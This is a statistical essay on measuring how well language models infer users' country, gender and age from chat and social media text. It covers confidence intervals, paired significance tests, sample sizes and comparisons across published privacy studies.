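For privacy, the gain over the baseline matters more than accuracy, because it measures what the text adds to what an adversary already knew. On complete histories, the 70B model gained 38 points for country, 10 for gender and 12 for age. Dividing each gain by the largest possible gain shows that reading the text removed 67% of the baseline's mistakes for country, 30% for gender and 20% for age. By this measure, the text reveals more about gender than about age, although the gain in points is smaller for gender.

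An average gain can hide severe exposure for some people. The model found only about half of the Pakistanis, but when it answered "Pakistan" it was right 98% of the time. An adversary looking for Pakistanis in a mixed set of logs could therefore identify about a hundred people with near certainty. An advertiser looking for women would benefit less, but 76% of the users the model called women were women, compared with 34% of the cohort. Precision is the more useful score for an adversary who acts only on certain answers, and recall shows what share of the group is at risk.

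People whom the model gets wrong are less exposed, but the mistake may harm them. For example, an advertiser may take a woman who writes code for a man and never show her adverts meant for women. Low accuracy for the 59 oldest users therefore doesn't mean they are safe from harm. Confident errors are the best measure of this harm, because a company is more likely to act on a guess made with 90% confidence than on one made with 40%.

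OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) announced a ChatGPT feature that applies extra safeguards to accounts that probably belong to someone under 18. The system also uses account information, so its accuracy doesn't measure inference from text alone. According to The Decoder, which cites the Wall Street Journal, it classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The same article mentions roughly 100 million weekly users under 18, so that rate would mean 12 million misclassified minors. It corresponds to a recall of 88% for minors, but doesn't show how many adults the system takes for teenagers. Those adults can correct the mistake by verifying their age, which in some cases means submitting an official ID or a selfie video, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes.

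## How much 100 labelled cases can show

A model's measured accuracy on 100 people depends partly on which people happen to be in the sample. Its true accuracy is what researchers would find by testing an unlimited number of similar people. A confidence interval gives the range of true accuracies that fit the measured result. If researchers compute a 95% interval for every test they run, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true accuracy.

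The textbook interval is the measured accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a measured accuracy *p* on *n* cases, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of models whose true accuracy they had set themselves. With 100 cases, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. It also shrinks to zero width when a model gets every case right or every case wrong. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

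[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula comes from asking which true accuracies would put the measured one within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the true accuracy instead of the measured one. For the 70B model's 83 correct countries out of 100, the centre is 0.818 and the half-width 0.073, so the interval runs from 74% to 89%. The textbook version gives 76% to 90%, so the choice of formula matters little at this accuracy. The whole four-model table looks like this with Wilson intervals:

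| Model | Country | Gender | Age bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 68% (58–76) | 62% (52–71) | 38% (29–48) |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 72% (63–80) | 66% (56–75) | 41% (32–51) |
| Qwen3 32B | 77% (68–84) | 71% (61–79) | 46% (37–56) |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 83% (74–89) | 76% (67–83) | 51% (41–61) |

These intervals account only for random sampling error, not for wrong labels or for differences between paid online workers and other ChatGPT users.

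### Which gaps are larger than chance

In every column, the intervals of neighbouring models overlap heavily. Even the smallest and largest models overlap slightly on country, but that doesn't make them equal, because both would have to be at the far end of their ranges at once. A direct test divides the gap by its own standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for two models tested on separate samples:

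*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

If two models were equally good, *z* would fall outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time. The p-value, calculated from *z*, is the chance of a gap at least this large between equally good models.

On country, the 70B model leads the 32B model by 6 points with a standard error of 5.6 points, so *z* is about 1.1 and the p-value is 0.29. The true gap could be anywhere from 17 points in favour of the 70B model to 5 points in favour of the 32B model. Between the 70B and 8B models, *z* is about 2.5 for country, 2.2 for gender and 1.9 for age. The 100 cases therefore support the claim that the 70B model is more accurate than the 8B model on country and gender, and come close to supporting it for age. They don't support the claim that the 70B model is more accurate than the second-most accurate model on any of the three.

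Four models form six pairs, which gives 18 comparisons across three attributes. Only the two just mentioned pass 1.96. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, points out that a ranking implies many tests and so needs a stricter threshold. The simplest correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, and with 18 tests neither result would pass. This correction is too strict for someone who planned from the start to ask only whether accuracy rises with size. A single test for a trend across all four models, treating each step up in size as equal, gives *z* of 2.6 for country, 2.3 for gender and 2.0 for age. The upward trend is therefore better supported than the difference between any two successive sizes.

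### When both models see the same people

These tests assume that each model had its own sample. If two models guess about the same 100 people, a paired comparison is usually more sensitive, because neither model can benefit from an easier sample. The usual method, McNemar's test, excludes people whom both models got right or both got wrong, since those cases don't show which model is better. The remaining cases are wins, where only the first model was right, and losses, where only the second was.

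*MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares language models on Yiddish, describes the exact version of the test. If the models are equally good, each remaining case is a coin toss. Six wins and no losses then have a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.03. A six-point gap on 100 people can come from many different counts:

| 70B right, 32B wrong | 32B right, 70B wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
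| 10 | 4 | 0.18 |
| 19 | 13 | 0.38 |

The last row is roughly what to expect if one model's success with a person were unrelated to the other's. Models tend to find the same people easy, so the actual split is probably closer to one of the rows above. But a single loss raises the p-value above 0.05. For gender and age, where the 70B model leads by five points, even 5 wins and no losses give a p-value of only 0.06. Given the published accuracies, neither of those leads can be significant in this test, whichever people each model got right.

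The gap between the largest and smallest models is more robust. On country, the 70B model missed 17 people, so the 8B model can have beaten it on at most 17. In that worst case, the 70B model would have beaten the 8B model on 32, and the p-value would still be 0.044. The gender gap would be significant if the 70B model lost on up to 15 people, and the age gap if it lost on up to 12. Both conditions are plausible if the models tended to struggle with the same people.

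Zaman and Garimella don't publish counts of wins and losses, and it is unclear whether the four models shared a sample, so nobody outside the project can run the paired test. A file with one row per person, marking each model right or wrong, would show whether they did and let others run the test without revealing any messages. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) sets a good example by reporting Wilson intervals, McNemar's test and the raw score on every case for all 19 models. For larger counts, it uses the approximation (|*b* − *c*| − 1)²/(*b* + *c*), where *b* and *c* are the wins and losses. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The software library *evalci* (2026) switches from the exact test to this approximation at 25 wins and losses combined.

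### What the same order on three attributes adds

The four models rank in order of size for country, gender and age. If they were equally accurate, this would happen by chance one time in 24 for a single attribute, and one time in 13,824 for all three if the attributes were unrelated. But the 300 guesses per model may concern the same 100 people, and all three attributes may be easy to guess for someone who writes long, revealing messages. In the extreme case, the second and third attributes would add no evidence, and the probability would still be one in 24.

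Miller treats this as a problem of clustered questions, such as several questions about one passage in a reading test. Ignoring the clusters can make a result look far more precise than it is. On one reading test, accounting for them tripled the standard error.

In the four-model table, the 70B model is right 70% of the time and the 8B model 56%, averaged over the three attributes. The *z* for this gap is 3.7 if a person's three results are unrelated and 2.2 if they are perfectly correlated. The true value is probably nearer 3.7, since recognising someone's Portuguese doesn't help much with guessing their age. Either way, the consistent order strengthens the case that the largest model beats the smallest. It doesn't establish that the largest model beats the runner-up, because *z* for that gap is only 1.5 even if the three results are unrelated.

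Separate samples would be somewhat unlikely to produce this order. Even if the true accuracies were exactly those in the table, testing each model on a fresh sample of 100 cases would reproduce the full order on all three attributes less than one time in ten, assuming the attributes are unrelated. The order may be luck, or it may be weak evidence that the models were tested on the same cases.

### Reporting the score that won

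The best score among several models tends to overstate the winner's accuracy, because the winner was often lucky as well as good. Suppose four models all had a true accuracy of 77% and each was tested on a separate sample of 100 people. The best of the four scores would average about 81%. The bias is smaller when one model is clearly better than the rest, because that model would win without luck. Testing the winner again on new people removes the bias.

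On the whole Rutgers cohort, the 70B model's accuracy was 81% for country, 76% for gender and 52% for age. In the 100-case test it was 83%, 76% and 51%, so there is no sign that the small test seriously overstated the model's accuracy. The two results aren't entirely independent, because the 100 cases presumably come from the same cohort, but those cases make up less than a tenth of it.

The larger run also allows a better comparison than the table itself. Using the 70B model's accuracy on the whole cohort removes most of the uncertainty on its side, along with any luck that helped it win. The other three models still have only their 100 cases:

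| *z* for the 70B model's lead over | Country | Gender | Age bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 0.93 | 1.07 | 1.16 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 1.95 | 2.05 | 2.14 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.71 | 2.80 | 2.76 |

The lead over the 8B model is now clear for country, gender and age, even after correcting for testing three attributes. The lead over the 12B model is borderline, and the lead over the 32B model could still easily be due to chance. These comparisons assume that the small test used the same filtered text and scoring as the full run, which is likely but not certain.

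Choosing among prompts has the same effect as choosing among models. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed, some combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. Researchers should therefore report every combination they tried, or use some of the people to choose a combination and the others to measure its accuracy.

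### How many cases would be enough

Researchers can calculate the sample size before they start. They need to decide how small a gap they want to detect and how often they want to succeed if it is real, which statisticians call power. For separate samples, 80% power and the usual 5% threshold, the number of cases per model is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

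For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 77% and 83% accuracy, each model must be tested on about 690 people (7.85 × 0.318/0.0036). With 100 people per model, the chance of detecting this gap is only about one in five. With 100 people, an 80% chance requires a gap of 17 to 19 points, depending on the attribute, and no gap in the four-model table is that large.

Pairing reduces the number considerably. Kotawala reanalysed 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard and found that the paired test typically needed 2.15 times fewer cases than the formula for separate samples. Applied to the gaps between the 32B and 70B models, that ratio gives these sample sizes:

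| Gap to detect | Separate samples, per model | Same people, if pairing helps as much |
|---|---|---|
| Country, 77% against 83% | 690 | 320 |
| Gender, 71% against 76% | 1,220 | 570 |
| Age bracket, 46% against 51% | 1,560 | 730 |

The saving ranged from 1.6 to 2.75 in the middle half of Kotawala's comparisons, but it may differ for demographic guesses because the leaderboard used ordinary question-and-answer tests. Kotawala also warns about the shortcut of taking the sample size from a calculator for separate samples and multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the models' results. With three of the five formulas and tools tested, including the popular G*Power, this gives half the sample size needed.

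The Rutgers cohort is large enough for all three paired sample sizes in the table. Zaman and Garimella already had survey answers for all 1,057 users, so they needed no new labels to test every model on everyone. Running the three smaller models once per attribute on each user's complete history would have taken about 9,500 guesses. They collected more than 63,000 from the 70B model.

Miller's general advice is that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. This is based on an example with invented but reasonable figures, in which detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions even with pairing. Kotawala found that 11 of the 40 leaderboard comparisons had too few cases to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power, even though the four tests used all had far more than 100 cases.

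#### Asking the same model again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer "25–34" once and "18–24" the next time for the same person. Both this randomness and the choice of people make a score uncertain. Asking each model several times and averaging the results reduces only the uncertainty from randomness. In one of Miller's invented examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in the answers is typically the larger source of uncertainty, so repetition can help a lot.

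Ten guesses about each of 100 donors are still evidence about only 100 people. Miller also advises against turning down the model's randomness setting just to get steadier scores, because this changes the model's behaviour and can even increase the total uncertainty.

#### Small groups within the sample

A sample of 100 contains far fewer cases from any one group. A random hundred from the Rutgers cohort, for example, would include about six people aged 45 or over. If a model recognised none of the six, its true recall could still be as high as 39%, according to the Wilson interval. On the full cohort, the 70B model recognised none of the 59 people in this age group, which is much stronger evidence of low recall because it lowers the upper limit to 6%.

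Other groups are also small in a random sample of 100. It includes about 34 women, so a recall of 50% for them has an interval of 34% to 66%. For Pakistanis, who number about 18, the same recall has an interval of 29% to 71%. Comparing how well two models recognise such groups requires far more people from each. The practical solution is to oversample small groups, then weight each group by its true share when calculating overall accuracy.

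F1 needs a different method because it isn't a simple average over people. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrapping, the common method of drawing new samples from the data itself, gives intervals that are too narrow for small tests. They recommend counting the four kinds of result for a group (correctly included, wrongly included, wrongly left out and correctly left out) and adding one to each count. A program then draws thousands of sets of proportions that fit these counts, using a Dirichlet distribution, and computes F1 for each set. The middle 95% of these F1 scores is the interval. A rougher formula in the same paper gives a margin of error for the 70B model's F1 for women of about 15 points either way with 100 people, and about 5 with the full cohort.

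### Adding model labels to a few true ones

A company might have thousands of chat histories but only be able to survey 100 of the users for true labels. Using a model to label the rest can give a wrong estimate, as the Rutgers results show. The 70B model answered "female" in 23% of its usable replies, while 34% of the users were women. Treating its guesses as labels would give a narrow interval of about 20% to 26% for the share of women, which excludes the true 34%. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) tried this approach on several real datasets, and the interval from uncorrected predictions missed the true value every time.

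The method that gives the paper its name uses the true labels to correct the model's bias. Hofer, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference*, apply it to measuring a system's accuracy with the help of a second model that judges each answer. Let *f*(*x*) be the judge's verdict, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and let *y* be the verdict according to the true label. With *n* truly labelled cases and *N* others, the estimate is

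(1/*N*) Σ *f*(*xⱼ*) + (1/*n*) Σ (*yᵢ* − *f*(*xᵢ*))

The first term is the judge's average on the unlabelled cases, and the second is its average error on the labelled ones. Suppose a model guessed correctly for 77 of 100 surveyed users, while the judge marked 72 of the 100 guesses as correct, along with 70% of the guesses about 5,000 other users. The judge's average on the surveyed users is five points too low, so adding five points to 70% gives a corrected estimate of 75%. If the judge was wrong about 11 of the 100 guesses, the standard error is 3.3 points, compared with 4.2 from the 100 labels alone. Without the judge, it would take about 160 labels to get the same standard error.

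The gain depends on how good the judge is. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the judge's verdicts by an adjustable weight. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased, and a well-chosen weight never increases the uncertainty. If the judge is useless, the best weight is zero, and the estimate uses only the 100 true labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many true labels a study needs. When the predictions are uninformative, these are the same as the ordinary sample-size formulas.

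Attribute inference is a hard case for this method. To check reliably whether "male" was the right guess, a judge must be able to infer the user's gender accurately itself. If it relies on the same stereotypes as the model it is judging, it will approve many of the wrong guesses. The correction removes the resulting bias from the estimate, but the confidence interval may hardly narrow.

Baumann and colleagues also found limits when they tested social science hypotheses. Using 100 human labels alone produced false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when they added model labels without correction. Corrections brought false positives down to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. These rates don't apply directly to accuracy estimates, because the tests were for relationships between variables. Still, 100 human labels are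 a better basis for a claim on their own than when combined with thousands of uncorrected model labels.

### A study with a small sample and a large one

In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave web-browsing models only a username on X (formerly Twitter) and had them look up the account and guess the owner's age, gender, class and politics. They tested the models on two very different samples.

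The researchers created 48 accounts for the small sample, one for every combination of four age classes, two genders, two political orientations and three levels of income and status. GPT-4o wrote 30 posts for each account, and assistants published them over 15 days. X suspended 21 of the accounts, leaving 27. The large sample came from a 2018 survey on Prolific, in which participants gave their Twitter names and reported their own demographics. Of the 1,901 accounts, 1,384 were still active under the same name.

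| Accuracy (95% interval) | Gender | Age class |
|---|---|---|
| Invented accounts, GPT-4o | 93% (78–98) | 45% (28–62) |
| Invented accounts, o3 | 93% (78–98) | 31% (17–49) |
| Invented accounts, Llama-3-8B-Web | 41% (26–59) | 24% (12–42) |
| Survey accounts, GPT-4o | 78% (76–80) | 72% (70–74) |
| Survey accounts, o3 | 79% (77–81) | 90% (88–91) |

The intervals were calculated with the Wilson formula for 29 and 1,384 cases. Alizadeh and colleagues write that they analysed 27 invented accounts, but the number was probably 29, because accuracies such as 0.31 and 0.24 fit 29 cases and are impossible with 27. Using 27 would hardly change the intervals.

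A small sample can establish a very large difference. On gender, both OpenAI models beat Llama by 52 points, far more than chance would explain. Llama didn't answer "female" for any of the invented accounts. Smaller gaps are unreliable. On age, GPT-4o leads o3 by 14 points among the invented accounts, which is about one standard error, but o3 leads by 18 points among the survey accounts. The two sets of accounts differ in kind as well as number, so chance may not fully explain the reversal. Even so, someone who used the small test to choose a model for guessing age would have chosen the less accurate one for real users.

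The 90% for age is less impressive than it looks, because always answering "adult" would also be right for most people. The "adult" class runs from 25 to 64, and the median age in the survey was 33. The narrow interval does not account for this, because it measures only how much the score might change with other people from the same source.

The sampling uncertainty also doesn't include the effect of choosing a prompt. Alizadeh and colleagues tried three wordings, each with either the username or a link to the profile, and reported the combination that did well most consistently. They chose it using the same data they reported, which could inflate the results. Any inflation is probably slight in the survey, because the same combination had also done well on the invented accounts. But o3's lead on age ranged from 4 to 20 points depending on the combination, a spread much larger than the uncertainty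 from sampling 1,384 people.

Alizadeh and colleagues are mostly careful about the small sample. They call its results a lower bound on what the models can do, because the accounts were new and sparse. They also write that the sample's size and wide intervals "preclude definitive conclusions" about gender and political bias, and that none of the apparent effects of profile pictures or followed accounts is statistically significant. They couldn't test the effect of bios because X suspended all 16 accounts without one.

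They are less careful about the suspended accounts, which showed only a name and a picture. Accuracy on gender didn't differ significantly between these and the surviving accounts, which they take as a sign that the models rely mainly on names. That may well be true, but this comparison is too small to establish it. With 21 accounts in one group and 27 in the other, even true accuracies of 90% and 70% would often produce no significant difference.

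## What published comparisons show about model size

The four-model table has only 100 cases per attribute, too few to judge how accuracy changes at each step from its smallest model to its largest. Other researchers have tested more models on more labels, and some compared models that differ in little except size. In those comparisons, models ten times larger were clearly more accurate, but the benefit of roughly doubling the size ranged from a large gain to none, even for the same two models.

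### Llama 2 on real Reddit profiles

In 2023, Staab and colleagues gave nine models the same prompt and scored them on the 1,066 PersonalReddit labels that the human labellers were at least quite certain about. Across eight attributes, Llama-2 7B got 51% of the labels right, Llama-2 70B got 66%, and GPT-4 got 85.5%.

The Llama result is good evidence about size because both models come from the same release, and the researchers ran both without quantisation and with the same low randomness setting. A gap of 15 points on 1,066 labels means the 70B model made about 160 more correct guesses, far more than chance would explain, even though the labels come from only 520 people. Going from 7B to 70B is 3.3 doublings, so the gain is about 4.5 points per doubling.

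A larger model might also score better because it remembers the comments from its training data. Staab and colleagues checked for this by giving models the beginnings of 720 longer comments and comparing the continuations with what the users had written. The close matches were two well-known jokes, thirteen web addresses and a few other passages that appear all over the internet. The check detects only near-verbatim memory, but the results make memory an unlikely explanation for a gap of 15 points.

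GPT-4's lead of almost 20 points over Llama-2 70B is harder to interpret, because OpenAI has never published the model's size. Staab and colleagues write that the trend continues across developers if one accepts common estimates of model sizes, but those are outsiders' guesses. Some of GPT-4's remaining errors may be errors in the labels. When the researchers rescored it on the 222 labels that two labellers had independently agreed on, its accuracy rose by about seven points to 92.7%. Those labels are probably easier to guess as well as more reliable, so label errors probably don't explain the whole increase.

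### SynthPAI and its invented people

Staab and colleagues never released PersonalReddit, so other researchers can't run newer models on it. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) describes a public replacement, SynthPAI, in which both the people and their comments are invented.

GPT-4 first wrote 300 profiles, each with a value for the same eight attributes and a description of how the person writes. The researchers checked the profiles by hand. A separate copy of GPT-4 then used each profile as its instructions and posted as that person in simulated Reddit threads. Each thread opened with a question likely to get people talking about themselves, such as how their feelings about dating had changed with age. The copies decided whether the topic would interest their character and replied to one another over several rounds. Their instructions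 were to write comments that strongly reflected the profile without stating the attributes outright. This produced 7,823 comments in 103 threads, or about 26 comments per person.

GPT-4 also marked which comments revealed an attribute, and a human reviewer then read every comment. The reviewer rejected 676 of GPT-4's 4,748 marks, about one in seven, and added 658 that GPT-4 had missed. Yukhymenko and colleagues overstate the agreement when they write that the reviewer almost always agreed with GPT-4's marks.

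Finally, the researchers combined the marks into one label per person and attribute and compared each label with the person's original profile. The reviewer's conclusion matched the profile 83% of the time. The researchers discarded the labels that didn't match, which left 1,110, including 127 for location, 141 for gender and 148 for age.

SynthPAI's labels have an advantage over PersonalReddit's because the profile determines the correct answer. But the last step removed cases where the text had misled a careful reader. Real chat logs contain many such cases. In the Rutgers study, for example, the model took women for men because they wrote about programming. SynthPAI therefore excludes many of the people a model would be most likely to get wrong.

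#### Results for 18 models

Yukhymenko and colleagues tested 18 models and report that accuracy rose with size in every model family. The families with published sizes were Llama 2 (7B, 13B and 70B), Llama 3 (8B and 70B) and three models from Mistral. Newer generations also did better than older ones. GPT-4 was the most accurate model, at 76%, with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus close behind. Accuracies were about ten points lower than on PersonalReddit, but the models that appeared in both tests ranked in the same order.

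Large models did comparatively well on clues of hardness 4, which a person would have to look up. More than half of the location labels (73 of 127) have a hardness of 4 or 5, compared with 7 of the 141 gender labels and 7 of the 148 age labels. If large models do better mainly because they know more facts, their advantage should be greatest for location. The four-model table offers at most weak evidence of this, with a gain of 15 points for country and 13 for age. However, naming a country takes less local knowledge than naming a city.

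#### What synthetic text can show

Yukhymenko and colleagues asked 40 people to tell SynthPAI comments from real Reddit comments. The participants were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance. They judged one comment at a time, so the result shows that individual comments look real, but not that a whole profile contains as many clues as a real person's posts or that those clues point to the right answer as often.

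GPT-4 wrote the comments in SynthPAI, so those of a 55-year-old nurse reflect what GPT-4 associates with 55-year-old nurses. A model with the same associations will guess well whether or not they are true, which may have given GPT-4 an unfair advantage. But GPT-4 also came first on real Reddit comments, so this can't be the only reason for its lead.

SynthPAI is therefore suitable for ranking models by how well they pick up clues in a text, but not for estimating how often a model would be right about real people. Its ranking of the models agrees with PersonalReddit's, which is reassuring, but its designers modelled its topics and difficulty on PersonalReddit, so the two tests aren't independent.

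#### Answers that anyone can compare

AIMS's *SynthPAI*, a data page from a Stanford research group, announces the release of individual graded answers from 18 models on the SynthPAI dataset, with 1 for right, 0 for wrong and 0.5 in between. Anyone can use them for paired comparisons, such as McNemar's test on Llama-2 7B and Llama-2 70B.

AIMS lists 8,776 items, almost eight times the 1,110 labels that Yukhymenko and colleagues describe, so an item is evidently not the same as a label. Several items may concern the same person, so resampling whole profiles (the file has 294) is safer than resampling single items. Half marks also need a scoring rule, chosen before looking at the results. Counting 0.5 as wrong is the simplest rule and the closest to the strict accuracies that most papers report.

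### The same two models in three tests

Staab and colleagues released 525 synthetic examples in place of their real data, and these have become a common test. They made the examples by having GPT-4 play both an interviewer, who asked one question, and an invented person, who answered it. Each prompt targeted one attribute at one level of difficulty. The researchers generated more than 1,000 replies from 40 invented people, then removed those without the intended clue. Each example is a single short reply, so the test measures what a model can infer from very little text.

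Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, used both the 525 examples and SynthPAI to test ways of protecting text. To measure the protection, they first had to measure how well each model guessed from unprotected text. Those baseline accuracies double as a comparison of models:

| Model | Parameters | 525 examples | SynthPAI |
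|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | 1B | 33.1% | |
| Llama-3.2 | 3B | 54.1% | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 7B | 49.7% | 41.5% |
| Llama-2 | 7B | 53.7% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 57.5% | |
| Llama-3.1 | 8B | 57.1% | 54.5% |
| Llama-2 | 13B | 56.2% | 44.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | undisclosed | 67.6% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | 68.4% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 71.2% | 70.6% |

Llama-2 13B guessed 13 more of the 525 examples correctly than Llama-2 7B, a lead of 2.5 points that could easily be due to chance. On SynthPAI, it guessed three fewer correctly out of about 1,100 labels. The SynthPAI result conflicts, at least for the step from 7B to 13B, with Yukhymenko and colleagues' finding that accuracy rose with size in every model family. A real gain of a few points would fit both sets of results, because a small difference can change sign from one run to the next.

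A third test of the same pair gave a very different result. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) compare several kinds of privacy attack in *On the Privacy of LLMs*. For the first version of the paper, from May 2026, they ran both Llama 2 models on the 525 examples. Average accuracy was 37.3% for the 7B model and 53.5% for the 13B model, a gain of 16.2 points for less than a doubling in size. They call this a strongly positive relationship between size and accuracy.

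On the same examples, the two studies report nearly the same accuracy for the 13B model but differ by 16 points for the 7B model. A likely cause is that the 7B model often gave answers in the wrong format and Yan and colleagues recovered more of them. Even when Makhlouf and colleagues accepted a correct answer anywhere in the 7B model's first three guesses, it reached only 50.1%, less than its first guesses alone achieved in Yan and colleagues' study. The way of averaging can't explain the difference, because averaging over the eight attributes instead of over the examples changes Yan and colleagues' figure for the 13B model by only about 0.1 points. So most of the 16-point gain probably came from how the researchers obtained and read the answers, rather than from model size.

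Accuracy rises most steeply among the smallest models in the table. On the 525 examples, it rose by 21 points from 1B to 3B, but by only three from 3B to 8B. Very small models may lack a basic ability the task needs, such as following the instructions, and gains may slow once models have it. But the 1B and 3B models are from Llama 3.2 and the 8B model is from Llama 3.1, so the comparison spans two releases.

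### Location, gender and age separately

An average over eight attributes can hide large differences between them. Some of the published results give separate accuracies for the three attributes in the running example:

| Model and data | Location | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, PersonalReddit | 86.2% | 97.8% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4, SynthPAI | 80.0% | 92.8% | 69.4% |
| Llama-2 13B, 525 examples | 73.6% | 79.2% | 36.4% |

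The last row, from Yan and colleagues, is based on very few examples. They don't state how many each attribute has, but their percentages fit 72 examples for location, 53 for gender and 55 for age. Adding the counts that fit the other five attributes' percentages gives exactly 525 examples and 295 correct guesses, which matches the 56.2% in the larger table. With only 53 examples, the 95% interval for gender runs from about 67% to 88%.

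Age was the hardest of the three to guess in every test, as in the Rutgers study. Gender was the easiest in these tests, whereas country was the easiest in the Rutgers study. One reason for the difference is that the model usually has to name a city in these tests, which is harder than naming a country. Another is that the tests leave out people whose text contains no hint of their gender.

The rows don't show how model size affects accuracy for each attribute, because both the models and the texts differ between rows. The four-model table is unusual in giving accuracies for each attribute at several known sizes. In that table, accuracy rises with size by nearly the same amount for country, gender and age, but the gains are so uncertain that the true gain for one attribute could be twice that for another.

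### When the smaller model is better

Models of about the same size can differ a lot in accuracy. Yan and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on SynthPAI, and their accuracies ranged from 41.5% to 54.5%. That 13-point spread is as large as the difference between the 8B and 70B models on age in the four-model table. On the 525 examples, the accuracies of the four models of this size differed by up to eight points.

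Newer small models can also beat older large ones. Llama-3.1 8B was ten points more accurate than Llama-2 13B on SynthPAI, a gap well beyond chance with about 1,100 labels. On the 525 examples, it led by only one point, or five correct guesses, which could be due to chance.

In an October 2026 revision of their paper, Makhlouf and colleagues tested ten open models on the 525 examples. They report that accuracy rose with size within Llama 2 and within the newer Qwen3 family, but larger models were not always more accurate than smaller ones from other families. Llama-2 13B was less accurate than several smaller models, and Google's Gemma 4 12B was more accurate than Qwen3 14B. They conclude that model size alone is not a reliable guide to the risk.

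The accuracies from Yan and colleagues support the point about Llama-2 13B, which was slightly less accurate than both Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B on the same examples. The result for Gemma and Qwen is weaker evidence because the two models differ by only two billion parameters, about a fifth of a doubling. Even if accuracy rose steadily by five points per doubling, the larger model would lead by only one point, and a small advantage in training could easily outweigh that.

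Makhlouf and colleagues write in their recommendations that attribute inference "improves with model scale". This is compatible with their results if it refers to models within one family, but it would mislead someone choosing between models from different developers.

#### Small models trained for the task

All of these models guessed without any training on labelled authors. How they compare with a much smaller program trained on labelled examples depends on the attribute and the amount of labelled data.

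Staab and colleagues tested GPT-4 on data from a 2018 contest in which programs guessed the gender of Twitter users from 100 tweets each. Half of the users were women, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best contest entry for English text, trained on 3,000 labelled users, was right 82.2% of the time. GPT-4 was right about 1,715 of 1,900 users, or 90%, without this training. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers couldn't get the contest's test set and sampled users from its training set instead. But the top three entries were within 1.2 points of one another, so GPT-4's lead of eight points is substantial.

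In one test in the same paper, the trained program did slightly better than GPT-4. The test used census records of immigrants in New York instead of text, and the task was to predict one fact, such as gender or place of birth, from a few others, such as income and occupation. The program was XGBoost, the decision-tree method that Zaman and Garimella also used, trained on about 100,000 records. GPT-4 almost matched it on place of birth, income and gender without being given any of those records.

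On real chat histories, Zaman and Garimella's XGBoost classifier also came close to Llama-3.3 70B on age, but not on country or gender. A large model is therefore most useful to someone who has no labelled users, since a program that runs on a laptop may do about as well on some attributes when trained on thousands of them.

### Models of undisclosed size

The most accurate models in these tests come from companies that don't publish parameter counts. These models' results show roughly what an adversary could achieve with them, but outsiders can't plot their accuracy against size.

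In the May version of their paper, Makhlouf and colleagues also gave the 525 examples to four newer models. Google's Gemini 3 reached an average accuracy of 68.7% and DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 67.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on the person's current city, and xAI's Grok 4 did best on occupation and relationship status. Every model guessed the exact age only about 20% of the time, but the best model reached 69% when guesses within five years counted as correct. Llama-2 13B reached 36% in the study by Yan and colleagues, probably under the same rule. With 55 age examples, the difference is about 18 people.

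Comparing models across papers is unreliable even when the papers share a dataset. Makhlouf and colleagues describe all models as close to perfect on gender, but Yan and colleagues measured 79% for Llama-2 13B on the same examples. Results for DeepSeek-V3.2 also differ between papers. In the anonymisation test by Shen and colleagues, which probably used these examples too, it got only 59% of locations right, fewer than Llama-2 13B in the table above. This is weak evidence that the older, smaller model is better at recognising cities, because the two papers probably differed in which examples they kept and in how exact an answer had to be.

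Strong models also score similarly on the 525 examples. GPT-3.5 (2022) got only four fewer right than Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), although the two were ten points apart on SynthPAI. GPT-4 scored 73.7% on the 525 examples in 2023, but Staab and colleagues gave it the interviewer's question as well as the reply. Since then, the strong models in these studies have scored between 68% and 71%.

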